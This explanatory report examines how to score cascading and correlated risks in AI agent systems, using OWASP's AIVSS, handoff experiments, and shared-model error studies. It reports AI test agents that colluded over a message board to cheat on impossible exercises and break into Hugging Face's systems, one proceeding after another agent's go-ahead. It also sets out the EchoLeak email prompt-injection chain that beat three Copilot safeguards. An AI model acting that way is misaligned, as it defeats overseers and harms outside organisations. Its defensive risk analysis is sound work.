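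OWASP's own documents apply this distinction inconsistently. AIVSS defines a cascade as starting with a compromise, but its examples include false statements that a model produces by accident, and agents that each follow safe instructions and do damage only in combination. Another example, the poisoning of training data, is a way to start a cascade rather than a cascade itself. Sotiropoulos's slides explain how cascades happen in almost the same words they use for memory poisoning, though this may be a copying error.

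The overlap matters to a company that uses the list as a template for its risk register. If the company with the email assistant added a fourth row called "cascading failures", with its own likelihood and impact, it would count the same $1 million loss twice, because the cascade's harm is already recorded under B. Recording the cascade as a link between A and B avoids this.

OWASP says that its categories overlap and that some repetition is intentional, because real incidents combine several risks. A team can use the categories as a reminder to look for links between risks, but they are less suitable as a list of separate events whose scores can be added up.

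### A model of injections that pass between agents

Sharma and colleagues tried to describe mathematically how an attack spreads. They built on Lee and Tiwari (2024), who demonstrated a malicious prompt that copies itself from one agent to another "much like a computer virus".

In Sharma and colleagues' model, an attacker first compromises one agent. Any agent that accepts messages from it may then become compromised too. They write p for the probability that a receiving agent fails to reject a malicious message from a particular sender. An agent escapes only if it rejects the malicious messages from every compromised sender, so its probability of compromise is

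1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ),

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for its n compromised senders. For example, if an agent receives messages from two compromised agents and each has a 30% chance of getting through, the probability of compromise is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%.

In this model, a low probability of compromise can still produce a large outbreak. If each compromised agent messages 20 others and 10% of those become compromised, each compromised agent infects two new ones on average. Each of these infects two more, and so on until there are no new agents to infect. If each compromised agent messaged only five others, it would infect 0.5 on average and the attack would usually die out. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning for diseases, where an outbreak can grow if each patient infects more than one other person on average.

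Sharma and colleagues describe their formula as idealised and simplistic. One weakness is that it treats each attempt as independent. If two compromised agents send the same malicious text and the receiver's filter misses the first copy, it will probably miss the second. The true probability in the example above would be closer to 30% than to 51%.

The model also measures damage by the number of compromised agents (the *blast radius*). A company would care more about losing one agent that can make payments than ten that summarise news articles. To set priorities with the model, the company would have to add the harm from each compromise and find values for p, which the formula treats as an input.

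*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* recommends inserting a known fault at the point where one agent hands work to another, then recording how far the fault spreads and whether anything detects it. Engineers have long used this method to test other systems that must not fail. If the next agent accepts the fault in 30 of 100 trials, the probability of acceptance, p, is about 0.30 for that fault and that pair of agents.

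### Experiments on handoffs between agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how often failures in simulated office workflows carried through to the final result. They built five workflows, each around a different risk, and ran each one with ten language models. The study covers 1,158 runs, including 138 supplementary ones.

In one workflow, an agent passes a user's question to a specialist agent that can read restricted records. In another, a finance manager says that he personally supports a discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Several agents then summarise the discussion, update the customer database and write to the customer. In a third, the system must choose a contract reviewer, and only one reviewer has access to the relevant company policy.

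The table shows how often a failure at an early stage reached the end.

| Workflow | Early failure | Times it occurred | Times it reached the end | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted records | The specialist reveals protected information | 73 | 70 | 96% |
| Discount | A handoff contains incorrect information | 96 | 36 | 38% |
| Contract review | The contract goes to the wrong reviewer | 149 | 6 | 4% |

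These shares are estimates of P(B | A), where A is the early failure and B is the final one. For the restricted records, Ma and colleagues also report that no safe answer from the specialist turned into a disclosure later, so P(B | not A) was zero. This is unsurprising if the first agent had no other source for the information. The specialist had a channel for checking what the user was allowed to see but did not use it in any of the 90 runs.

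The range from 4% to 96% is the most useful result for anyone scoring threats, because it means no standard figure can represent the chance that a failure cascades. The shares aren't strictly comparable, since each workflow had its own definition of reaching the end. In the contract workflow, the failure had to pass through several stages up to final approval, so there were more chances to stop it.

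The choice of model also made a large difference. Protected information reached the user in 11% of runs with one model and in 100% with several others, although each model had only nine runs. No model was the safest across all five workflows. A company that measures a conditional probability for one model would need to measure it again after switching to another.

In a fourth workflow, several customer service agents could each pay compensation up to their own limit. In 47 of 60 runs, their combined payments exceeded the company's overall cap. OWASP counts such cases as cascading failures, but the definition by conditional probability does not fit them well because no single payment was a failure.

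Among other repairs, the team changed the restricted-records workflow so that it passed the user's permissions to the specialist along with the question. In 20 new runs with one model, no protected information reached an unauthorised user, and the system still answered the question every time. This is better evidence of what caused the failures than the counts in the table, because the team changed one part of the workflow and the failures stopped. However, 20 runs are too few to show that the repair always works, because a repair that failed one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of showing no failures in 20 runs.

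These experiments had no attackers. The agents made the errors themselves, in workflows the team had designed to make such errors possible. An attacker who wants protected information would look for the weakest handoff and try repeatedly, so the success rate could be higher than in the table. But companies add safeguards that a simulation may lack, which could make the rate lower.

### EchoLeak, a chain in a commercial product

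EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, closely resembles the link between A and B in the running example. Copilot is an AI assistant that can read a user's emails and company files. Researchers at the security firm Aim Security found the flaw and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and both companies made it public in June. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

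The attacker sent an employee an email that looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then put confidential information in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send the information to the attacker, without the employee having to click on anything.

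The attack got past all three of Microsoft's safeguards against it. One filter checked incoming text for malicious instructions, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a third control limited which websites the software could contact. Reddy and Gujral note that an attacker who had defeated only the first two could have obtained data only if the employee clicked on a link. Defeating the third made the leak automatic, so the probability of a leak given a successful injection rose from the probability that an employee clicks to near certainty.

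The probability of getting past a safeguard depends on how much the attacker has prepared, so an average over random attempts can be far too low. If each of the three safeguards against this attack stopped nine out of ten attempts and they worked independently, only one attempt in a thousand would pass all three. But an attacker with their own copy of the product can practise until every step works, and may then succeed almost every time until the company repairs one of the safeguards.

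A related attack, ShadowLeak, gives some support for this. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent search a connected inbox and send private data to an outside address. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked in all of their repeated controlled tests.

Official scores for EchoLeak treat the whole chain as one weakness. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft gave it a CVSS score of 9.3 (critical), while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). A company can't use either score to work out how much safer it would be if it repaired only one of the three safeguards. OWASP's lists also classify EchoLeak by how it began or what it violated, rather than as a cascading failure. Sotiropoulos and colleagues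 place it under agent goal hijacking, and AIVSS places it under access control violations.

EchoLeak shows that an attacker could use a chain of exploits to get from an email to confidential files in a widely used product, but not how often attackers succeed. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" refers to the product, as Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. Sotiropoulos and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they list EchoLeak among risks that are "not theoretical" and that early users have experienced. However, a victim would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken image, so a lack of customer complaints would be weak evidence that no attack took place.

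Controlled tests also don't account for attackers' goals. In the running example, P(B | A) is the share of successful prompt injections that lead to the misuse of documents, but some attackers may only want to embarrass the company. If attackers go after confidential files in one in ten successful injections and always succeed, P(B | A) is 10%, and stopping prompt injection is worth more than capping usage costs. If they do so in only one in twenty, P(B | A) is 5%, and the usage cap is worth more.

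## How separate systems fail from one shared cause

Systems can also fail together without a cascade. Suppose the company with the email assistant also runs a customer chatbot. Both products use the same language model but share no data and exchange no messages. If someone finds a wording that makes the model ignore its instructions, attackers can use it against both products at the same time. The model is a *common cause*, meaning a shared component or weakness that makes several systems fail together without any of them causing another's failure.

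A common cause can also be a software library, a login service or a false report that several systems read. Economists make a similar distinction about banks, as Ross, So and colleagues explain in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026). Contagion is when one bank's distress spreads to others through financial links. Common exposure is when the same shock hits many banks at once, for example because they all own an asset whose price falls.

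Cascades and common causes need different remedies. Isolating components stops a cascade because the failure can't spread between them. If the assistant and the chatbot run on separate networks, an attacker who controls one can't use it to reach the other. But the attacker can still send the same attack prompt to both. To deal with that, the company has to repair the shared model or use a different model in each product. Often only the provider can repair the shared model.

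### Ten products with a shared weakness

Suppose a company sells ten AI products, and each has a 5% chance every year of a compromise that costs $1 million. Expected losses add up whether or not the compromises are linked, so the expected total loss is 10 × 0.05 × $1 million = $500,000 a year. But the chance of many compromises in the same year depends heavily on what the products share.

| Relation between the failures | None fails | One to four fail | Five or more fail | Expected total loss |
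|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 59.9% | 40.1% | 0.006% | $500,000 |
| Partly shared | 68.9% | 29.5% | 1.6% | $500,000 |
| Always together | 95% | 0% | 5% | $500,000 |

If a company has ten products, each with a 1-in-20 chance of failing in a given year, its risk of losing several at once depends on whether the failures are linked. If they are independent, five or more products will fail in the same year about once every 16,000 years. If they always coincide, all ten will fail together once every 20 years on average. A company that could survive four failures but not five can ignore the risk of a fifth if the failures are independent, but not if they always coincide.

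In the middle row, a flaw in a shared model makes all ten products fail in 1.55% of years. In the other years, each product has an independent 3.5% chance of failing, so its overall chance of failing in a given year is still 5%.

The table also shows that a shared weakness makes years without failures more common. The company has no failures in 60% of years if its products fail independently and in 95% if they always fail together. A clean record over several years is therefore poor evidence that the products don't share a weakness.

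Statisticians measure how widely the yearly total varies by its *variance*, the average squared distance from the mean. Write σ² for the variance of one product's loss, N for the number of products and ρ (rho) for the average correlation between two products' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The variance of the total is the sum of N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of products, which average ρσ². This gives

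Nσ² × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

Independent products would have a total variance of Nσ², so correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (N − 1)ρ. With ten products and the middle row's correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, rises from about $690,000 to $1.33 million.

When failures are positively correlated, the variance in the number of systems that fail is higher than it would be if they failed independently. The ratio between the two grows with the number of systems, so a correlation that looks negligible for one pair can matter for a large group. With 1,000 systems and a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair, the variance is about eleven times as high.

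Ross and colleagues write the same result for the average of N systems instead of the total:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same. The second term is called a floor because adding systems never reduces the variance below it. Neither formula gives the chance of five or more failures, which can differ between two groups of products with the same average correlation.

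In the partly shared case, repairing the shared model would lower each product's likelihood from 5% to 3.5% and save $150,000 a year. Securing one product completely would save only $50,000 a year.

Suppose the company moves five of its ten products to a second model that is just as likely to have a flaw, but not the same flaw. The expected loss is still $500,000. The chance that all ten products fail drops from 1.55% to about 0.02%, but the chance that five or more fail roughly doubles, to 3.1%, because a flaw in either model now brings down five. The second model is worth paying for if the company could survive five failures but not ten. If five failures would ruin the company, splitting the products makes ruin more likely.

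### Why insurers limit losses that many clients share

Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clients, each with a 5% yearly chance of a $1 million claim from an AI failure. It expects to pay $50 million a year. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $7 million, and $75 million would cover the claims in more than 99.9% of years.

Now suppose all the clients use one model, which has a 1.55% chance each year of a flaw that affects them all. The expected payout could still be $50 million, but about once every 64 years the insurer would owe $1 billion. Premiums that cover the average loss would not cover a loss that large, so the insurer would need far more capital in reserve. Signing up more clients normally makes an insurer's results steadier, but here it mainly makes the worst loss larger.

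An insurer also can't easily estimate the chance of such a flaw from past claims. If the yearly probability is 1.55%, there is about an 86% chance that ten years of records contain no example. The insurer may not know which clients depend on which model either, since a client may buy software without knowing whose model runs inside it. Spreading clients across countries, which helps with earthquake risk, offers little protection here because a popular model has users everywhere.

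These are reasons for an insurer to exclude AI losses from ordinary policies, or to cap its total payout for any one event across all its clients. Ordinary property policies have long excluded war, which can damage thousands of insured buildings at once. An exclusion leaves the client with the loss, so a company whose policy covers isolated AI failures but excludes widespread ones should give more weight to common causes when it ranks its own threats.

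### When two safeguards miss the same attacks

Common causes also weaken backups. If a reactor has two emergency pumps of the same design, a single design fault could disable both. Engineers who assess reactor safety account for this with the *beta-factor model*. In this model, a fraction β (beta) of each component's failures come from a common cause that disables every component of that type, and the rest happen independently.

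Suppose an AI system has two safeguards, each of which misses 1 attack in 100, and a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause that makes both miss. The shared cause produces a double miss with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Each safeguard also misses for separate, independent reasons with probability 0.009, so both miss this way with probability 0.009² = 0.000081. The total probability of a double miss is about 0.00108, which is about eleven times the 0.01² = 0.0001 it would be if the safeguards were fully independent.

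Adding a third safeguard of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared cause would make it fail too. The chance that all three miss is 0.001 + 0.009³, or about 0.00100. Halving β would help more, reducing the chance that two safeguards both miss to about 0.0006.

This can change the ranking of the email assistant's threats. Suppose the company receives 330 hostile emails a year and protects the assistant with these two safeguards. If the emails succeed or fail independently of one another, the probability that at least one gets through is 30%, which is the company's estimate for threat A (prompt injection). If the company had assumed the safeguards were independent, it would have estimated only 3%. Stopping prompt injection would then seem worth about $13,000 a year instead of $120,000, and the company would rank it below the $25,000 cap on usage costs.

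The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause always defeats every safeguard. It also needs a value for β, which reactor engineers can estimate from long records of pump and valve failures. A company that has just bought an AI filter has no such records. The company could start with research on how often different models make the same mistakes, particularly if it uses one model to check another's work.

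### Evidence that AI models make the same mistakes

The largest study of this kind, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and one by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong.

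On the Stanford leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because even unrelated models would fairly often pick the same tempting wrong answer. Errors in the answer key would also inflate the figure, because two models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. The figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how often they fail on the same question.

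In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models (703 pairs) on ten sets of questions, with each model answering every question five times. To correct for wrong answers that tempt many models, they calculated how much more often each pair gave the same wrong answer than the pair's error rates and other models' choices on the same question would predict. A score of 0 means no more often than predicted, and 1 is the maximum.

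They also measured how differently the models write by testing how much better a program could compress two models' answers to 100 unrelated open-ended prompts together than separately. A larger improvement means the answers share more patterns. The average score for shared errors was 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 among those with the least similar. Choosing models that write differently might therefore reduce shared errors, but even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. The link between differences in writing and shared errors was also fairly weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for ability and similarity of meaning). The score hardly changed between the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning and those furthest apart.

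**Better models may share more errors.** Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Harder questions explained little of the trend.

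Ross and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends from exam questions to decisions. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, then calculated how closely the rest matched for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs with higher scores on general ability matched more closely. The average correlation was high enough that combining any number of models would remove at most about half the variance of a single one.

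Tieman and Markou point out that pairs which share a model are not independent, which makes the twenty-one pairs weaker evidence than twenty-one independent observations would be. Each of the seven models appears in six pairs, so one unusual model could produce much of the trend.

The evidence on buying from several companies is less clear. Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of sharing a provider, and conclude that more providers would not address the main source of correlation. But they list eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven of those contain only three pairs from the same company, and a test with so few pairs could easily miss a real effect. Kim and colleagues, with far more pairs, found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Stanford's. These differences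 are small next to the overall agreement of 42% and 60%, so buying from several companies probably helps only a little.

**Shared information can matter as much as shared design.** Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which AI traders bought and sold alongside others that traded at random. When the AI traders had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value than with random traders alone. The team then showed every AI trader the same false commentary, claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone.

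Each simulated market contained only one family of models, so the experiment didn't test whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues explain that, in theory, mixing families removes the correlation caused by shared design but not the correlation caused by shared information. A company that uses two different models therefore gets little protection if both rely on the same poisoned document.

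In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied groups of three or four agents that could not message each other. In each round, every agent decided whether to request a unit of a limited resource, such as electricity. The larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, though Mori and Johnson warn that other differences between the runs may explain part of the gap. Random choices matched to the supply would have overloaded it in 26% or 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up.

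Mori and Johnson attribute such overloads to agents that reason alike and so act together. But independent agents can also cause overloads if each asks too often, so the overload rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause. For example, if three independent agents share a supply of one unit and each requests it two-thirds of the time, they overload it in 74% of rounds.

Kim and colleagues give a more direct example of how shared judgements affect people. They simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas only 0.3% would have got none if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of these applicants may have been unsuited to the job, in which case the employers were right to reject them.

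None of this research measured attacks on real products. A company can't use 0.6 from a leaderboard as β or ρ in its own calculations, because the three numbers measure different things. Averages may also understate the danger from a well-prepared attacker, as with the safeguards in EchoLeak. The research provides stronger evidence against assuming independence by default than for any particular correlation.

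### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises and meant each to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The incident is hard to classify because the agents had much in common and also influenced one another.

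Several shared conditions could each push many agents towards cheating, even if the agents never communicated. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single internal research model. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that 93% of the exercises the agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI also ran the tests with fewer safeguards than it uses for customers.

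Copies of one model in similar difficulties had apparently found similar solutions on their own. When one agent set up the main message board, it did not know that others had started a different board about five hours earlier. OpenAI traces similar behaviour back to May.

There is also strong evidence of spread between agents. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them reported a way into Hugging Face's systems. Agents shared discoveries and assigned each other tasks. OpenAI describes one agent that wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm, but carried on after another agent posted a go-ahead. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have.

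To measure how much each factor contributed, an investigator would need to compare agents that used the board with agents that had the same model and exercises but no access to messages. METR's data cover only the first group. Even a comparison with agents that never found the board could mislead, because agents with impossible exercises were more likely to look for ways to cheat, and so to find the board.

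The most plausible reading is that so many agents were trying to cheat because of shared causes, and that hundreds of them attacked the same company on the same day because of messages. Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so a message that persuaded one was likely to persuade many others. Some still declined to take part, so copies of a model do not always act alike.

In response, OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly, which limits spread. It is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions, which changes the part the systems share. In a later test, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. This suggests that the reduced safeguards were an important shared cause, although OpenAI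 ran the test itself and did not recreate the incident.

The incident also shows why a count of failed systems is a poor guide to likelihood. The 700 of 1,200 agents that joined the attack are weak evidence that 58% would do so in similar conditions, because correlated observations carry less information than independent ones. Dividing the number of correlated observations by the variance factor gives a rough equivalent number of independent ones. If the correlation between agents were 0.3, the 1,200 agents would provide as much information as 1,200 ÷ (1 + 1,199 × 0.3), or about three, independent observations. A company that uses the incident to estimate how often AI agents attack outsiders should count it as roughly one event, not 700.

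## Scores that add a factor for cascades or correlation

The simplest way to allow for cascades is to keep the usual score and multiply it by one more number. The score becomes

likelihood × impact × (1 + c),

where c is a *cascade factor* that rates how strongly a threat is linked to others. A threat with no links has c = 0 and keeps its old score. With c = 1, the score doubles. The team adds one column to its spreadsheet and changes nothing else.

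Published scores for AI systems are usually more complicated. Some combine links between threats with other ratings, such as how much freedom an AI agent has. Others adjust the score for different reasons. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) starts from likelihood times impact and adds modifiers for context, governance, technical exposure, deployment and residual risk. To count a cascade, an assessor would have to include it under one of these five modifiers.

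### How large the factor would have to be

In the email assistant example, prompt injection (threat A) has an expected loss of $6,000 a year, compared with $20,000 for misuse of document access (B) and $25,000 for runaway usage costs (C). If the company sets c = 1 for A because A can lead to B, A's score rises to $12,000, which is still the lowest. A would overtake C only if c were above about 3.2, and c would have to be 19 for A's score to match the $120,000 that stopping prompt injection is worth.

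This number can be worked out from the link between the threats. Removing A saves A's own expected loss, which is P(A) × (loss from A). It also prevents the extra cases of B that A causes, which cost P(A) × [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × (loss from B). Dividing the second amount by the first gives

c = [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] × (loss from B ÷ loss from A).

For the email assistant, this is (0.40 − 0.02) × ($1,000,000 ÷ $20,000) = 0.38 × 50 = 19.

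A scale from 0 to 1 for c is therefore certain to be wide enough only if the second loss is no larger than the first. But cascades matter most when a minor failure leads to a serious one. If the first failure does no direct harm, no value of c is large enough, because any multiple of zero is zero. The leak of an agent's tool names comes close to this case, since it may do no harm by itself.

The company could add the cost of the cascade instead of multiplying by a factor. For threat A, this gives $6,000 + $114,000 = $120,000. However, a team that can calculate the $114,000 already knows what the fix is worth and does not need a factor.

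A small factor affects the ranking more when scores are made from levels than when they are in dollars. On the 1-to-3 scale, threat A scores 2, B scores 3 and C scores 6. With c = 1, A rises to 4 and overtakes B. It does not overtake B in dollars, because B's loss is fifty times A's, but the levels reduce that ratio to three.

The formula assumes that A causes all the extra cases of B, so it gives the wrong answer when A and B share a cause. If two chatbots fail together only because they run on one faulty model, P(B | A) is higher than P(B | not A), and the formula gives a positive c. The correct value is 0, because preventing one chatbot's failure does not make the other's less likely. A team that doubled both scores because the failures are correlated would overstate the expected loss. It would also miss the best fix, repairing the shared model, because the model has no row of its own.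 In the earlier example of ten products, that repair was worth three times as much as securing any one product. Doubling all ten scores would leave the products tied, but giving the model its own row would put it first.

A company that could not survive several failures in one year might still want to add a factor for correlation. The size of that factor should depend on how much the company can afford to lose, which a correlation rating does not measure.

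### OWASP's ten agent factors

AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for AI agents, starts from a flaw's CVSS severity score and adjusts it for the kind of agent affected. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with the same flaw could read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor without anyone's approval.

The assessor rates ten factors as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full):

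- acting without human approval
- control over outside tools
- taking instructions in ordinary language
- using information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
- memory that lasts between sessions
- the ability to change identity or permissions
- interaction with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

An agent that works alone scores 0 for interaction with other agents, one that coordinates with one or two known agents scores 0.5, and one in a complex network scores 1.

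An earlier version, 0.5, averaged the CVSS score and the sum of the ten factors. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used it to score 48 threats to a Google protocol that lets AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In one threat, an attacker plants false information that the agent reads before the user's approval is recorded, so that a valid signature covers a purchase the user didn't intend. The CVSS score is 8.3 and the ten factors add up to 6.5. The formula also multiplies by 0.97, because researchers have demonstrated the exploit but nobody has reported a real attack. The result is

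(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2.

The factors are meant to show how an agent worsens a weakness, but here they lowered the weakness's score by more than a point. This formula lowers the score unless the factor sum is at least 6% higher than the CVSS score. A weakness with a CVSS score of 9.5 would lose points even if all ten factors were at their maximum. The choice of formula mattered in practice because Aviv and colleagues built demonstrations for the eight threats that reached the "high" band.

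Version 0.8 corrects this. The formula is now

AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × T] × M.

T is the threat multiplier, which is 1 if attackers already use the weakness, 0.97 if a working exploit exists, and 0.5 if the weakness is only theoretical. M is the mitigation factor, which runs from 1 for weak or missing safeguards down to 0.67 for strong ones. The ten factors now add part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so only M can take the result below the CVSS score. With the same inputs, the shopping threat would score 8.3 + 1.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 9.4 instead of 7.2. The comparison is approximate because OWASP replaced one of the ten factors between the two versions.

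In OWASP's worked example for cascading failures, a customer-facing agent passes on a crafted message that makes the agents behind it fail. The CVSS score is 7.1 and the factor sum is 8, so the result is 7.1 + 2.9 × 0.8 × 0.97 = 9.4, which is critical. Only one of the ten factors is directly about links between agents. It adds less than 0.3 of a point, so rating it 0 would still give a critical score of 9.1. In the email assistant, the cascade from prompt injection to stolen documents happens inside a single agent, so this factor would be 0.

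The new formula also makes this factor less important for severe weaknesses. One of the shopping threats, the reuse of a payment authorisation that should work only once, has a CVSS score of 8.9. Under version 0.5, Aviv and colleagues scored it 6.3 for a single agent and 6.7 for several agents that could reuse the authorisation at the same time. Under version 0.8, the same ratings would give 9.3 and 9.4.

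OWASP says that amplification can significantly change the order of a list. In its own ten worked examples, it mostly raises everything towards the top:

| Severity | By CVSS score | By AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 3 | 7 |
| High | 3 | 3 |
| Medium | 3 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 |

The adjustment changes the order of only one pair of examples. Cascading failures rise from 7.1 to 9.4 and overtake identity impersonation, which rises from 7.4 to 9.3. But both are then in the critical band, and OWASP tells teams to give threats in the same band equal priority. For a team that follows this advice, the adjustment reduces the number of priority levels from four to two.

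AIVSS may not change the order of threats to the same agent, because many of its factors describe the agent and not the threat. If three threats each had a factor sum of 6 and a working exploit, CVSS scores of 4, 6 and 8 would become 7.5, 8.3 and 9.2, in the same order but with gaps less than half as wide. AIVSS is more useful for comparing threats to different agents. For example, it can rank a flaw in an agent that acts alone on live systems above the same flaw in one that only makes suggestions.

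### Three formulas with a separate term for chains

Other formulas have a term specifically for threats that combine or spread. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCPThreatHive*, built a platform that collects reports of threats to the tool protocol MCP and scores each one. The basic score is a weighted sum of four ratings, each with a maximum of 1:

R = 0.35 × severity + 0.30 × success rate + 0.20 × persistence + 0.15 × ease of exploitation.

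The platform multiplies R by 1.15 if the threat involves chaining several tools. The multiplier is 1.20 for attacks on a model's reasoning and 1.10 for threats that are hard to observe while the system runs. The platform then multiplies the result by 10 and caps the score at 10. For example, a threat with R = 0.62 would score 6.2 without chaining and 7.1 with it, which moves it from medium to high.

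Adding ratings instead of multiplying them means that a threat with the highest severity and persistence would score about 6 even if it were hard to carry out and its success rate were zero. Multiplying likelihood by impact would give the same threat a score of zero.

The Skill Agentic Risk Score, which Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) introduced in *SkillVetBench*, rates the danger of *skills*, which are add-ons that give an AI agent new abilities. A language model reads each skill and gives it five ratings from 0 to 3. The score is

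(2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7.

IFR is how easily someone can redirect the skill with their own instructions, DG is how sensitive the data is, and AI here stands for "action irreversibility". BR is how many people or systems the harm can reach, and CA is *chain amplification*. A skill's CA is 0 if combining it with other skills adds no danger, and 3 if doing so greatly increases what an attacker can do. Dividing by 2.7 makes the maximum score 10.

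Hossain and colleagues illustrate the formula with a hypothetical skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. Its ratings are 3, 2, 3, 1 and 2, so its score is 19.5 ÷ 2.7 = 7.2, or high. The score would be 5.7, or medium, if chaining added no danger, and 8.0 if it added as much as possible. The chain rating can therefore change any skill's score by at most 2.2 points.

Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula called FRIESA-K, which scores a sequence of failures instead of a single weakness:

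risk = (F × R × E × S × A) ÷ K.

F is how often the threat arises, R is how reachable the system is, E is how feasible the exploit is, S is the severity of the final harm, and A is how far the failure spreads or grows before it causes that harm. K, which measures how well the safeguards work, is the probability of a catastrophe without them divided by the probability with them.

One of their two examples is a warehouse robot that receives corrupted sensor data and reacts too late to avoid a collision. The safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophe from about 77% to 51% within a 0.75-second window, so K is about 1.5. With S at 1.8 million and A at 1.65, the risk is about 2.56 million. Without amplification (A = 1), it would be about 1.55 million. The numbers have no unit, and Karim and colleagues describe them as useful only for comparisons.

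Dividing by K lets a strong safeguard have a large effect. Suppose the company with the email assistant stops it from opening confidential files while it handles outside mail, and this reduces the probability that an injection leads to stolen files from 0.40 to 0.02. K for that sequence is 20, and the risk falls by 95%. In AIVSS, the mitigation factor can lower a score by at most a third.

The table compares how much the term for links can change each score.

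| Score | Term for links | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × impact × (1 + c), with c up to 1 | Cascade factor | Up to double |
| AIVSS 0.8 | Interaction with other agents | Fills up to a tenth of the gap between CVSS and 10 |
| MCPThreatHive | Chaining multiplier | 15% higher, up to the cap |
| Skill Agentic Risk Score | Chain amplification | Up to 2.2 points higher |
| FRIESA-K | Amplification | 25% and 65% higher in the two published examples |

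For prompt injection in the email assistant, the value of the fix is twenty times the expected loss. None of these terms is close to that size. The comparison is somewhat unfair to scores that stop at 10, which measure severity rather than dollars and cannot rise from 3 to 60. But if a company sorts its list by such a score to find the most valuable fix, a term this small is unlikely to move an important stepping stone from the bottom to the top.

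### What a factor is good for

Adding a factor takes little work. The assessor makes one more judgement per threat, or ten with AIVSS, and does not need a map of the system. This approach may be the only realistic option for a company with hundreds of threats and two people to assess them.

Adding a chain rating also makes assessors consider what a threat could lead to. An assessor who rates only the likelihood and impact of prompt injection can overlook everything beyond embarrassing replies, but choosing a chain rating requires them to at least consider whether the same injection could reach confidential files. The Skill Agentic Risk Score gives examples to help with this, such as a skill that reads data combined with one that sends data out. This exercise might be useful even if the resulting number is inaccurate.

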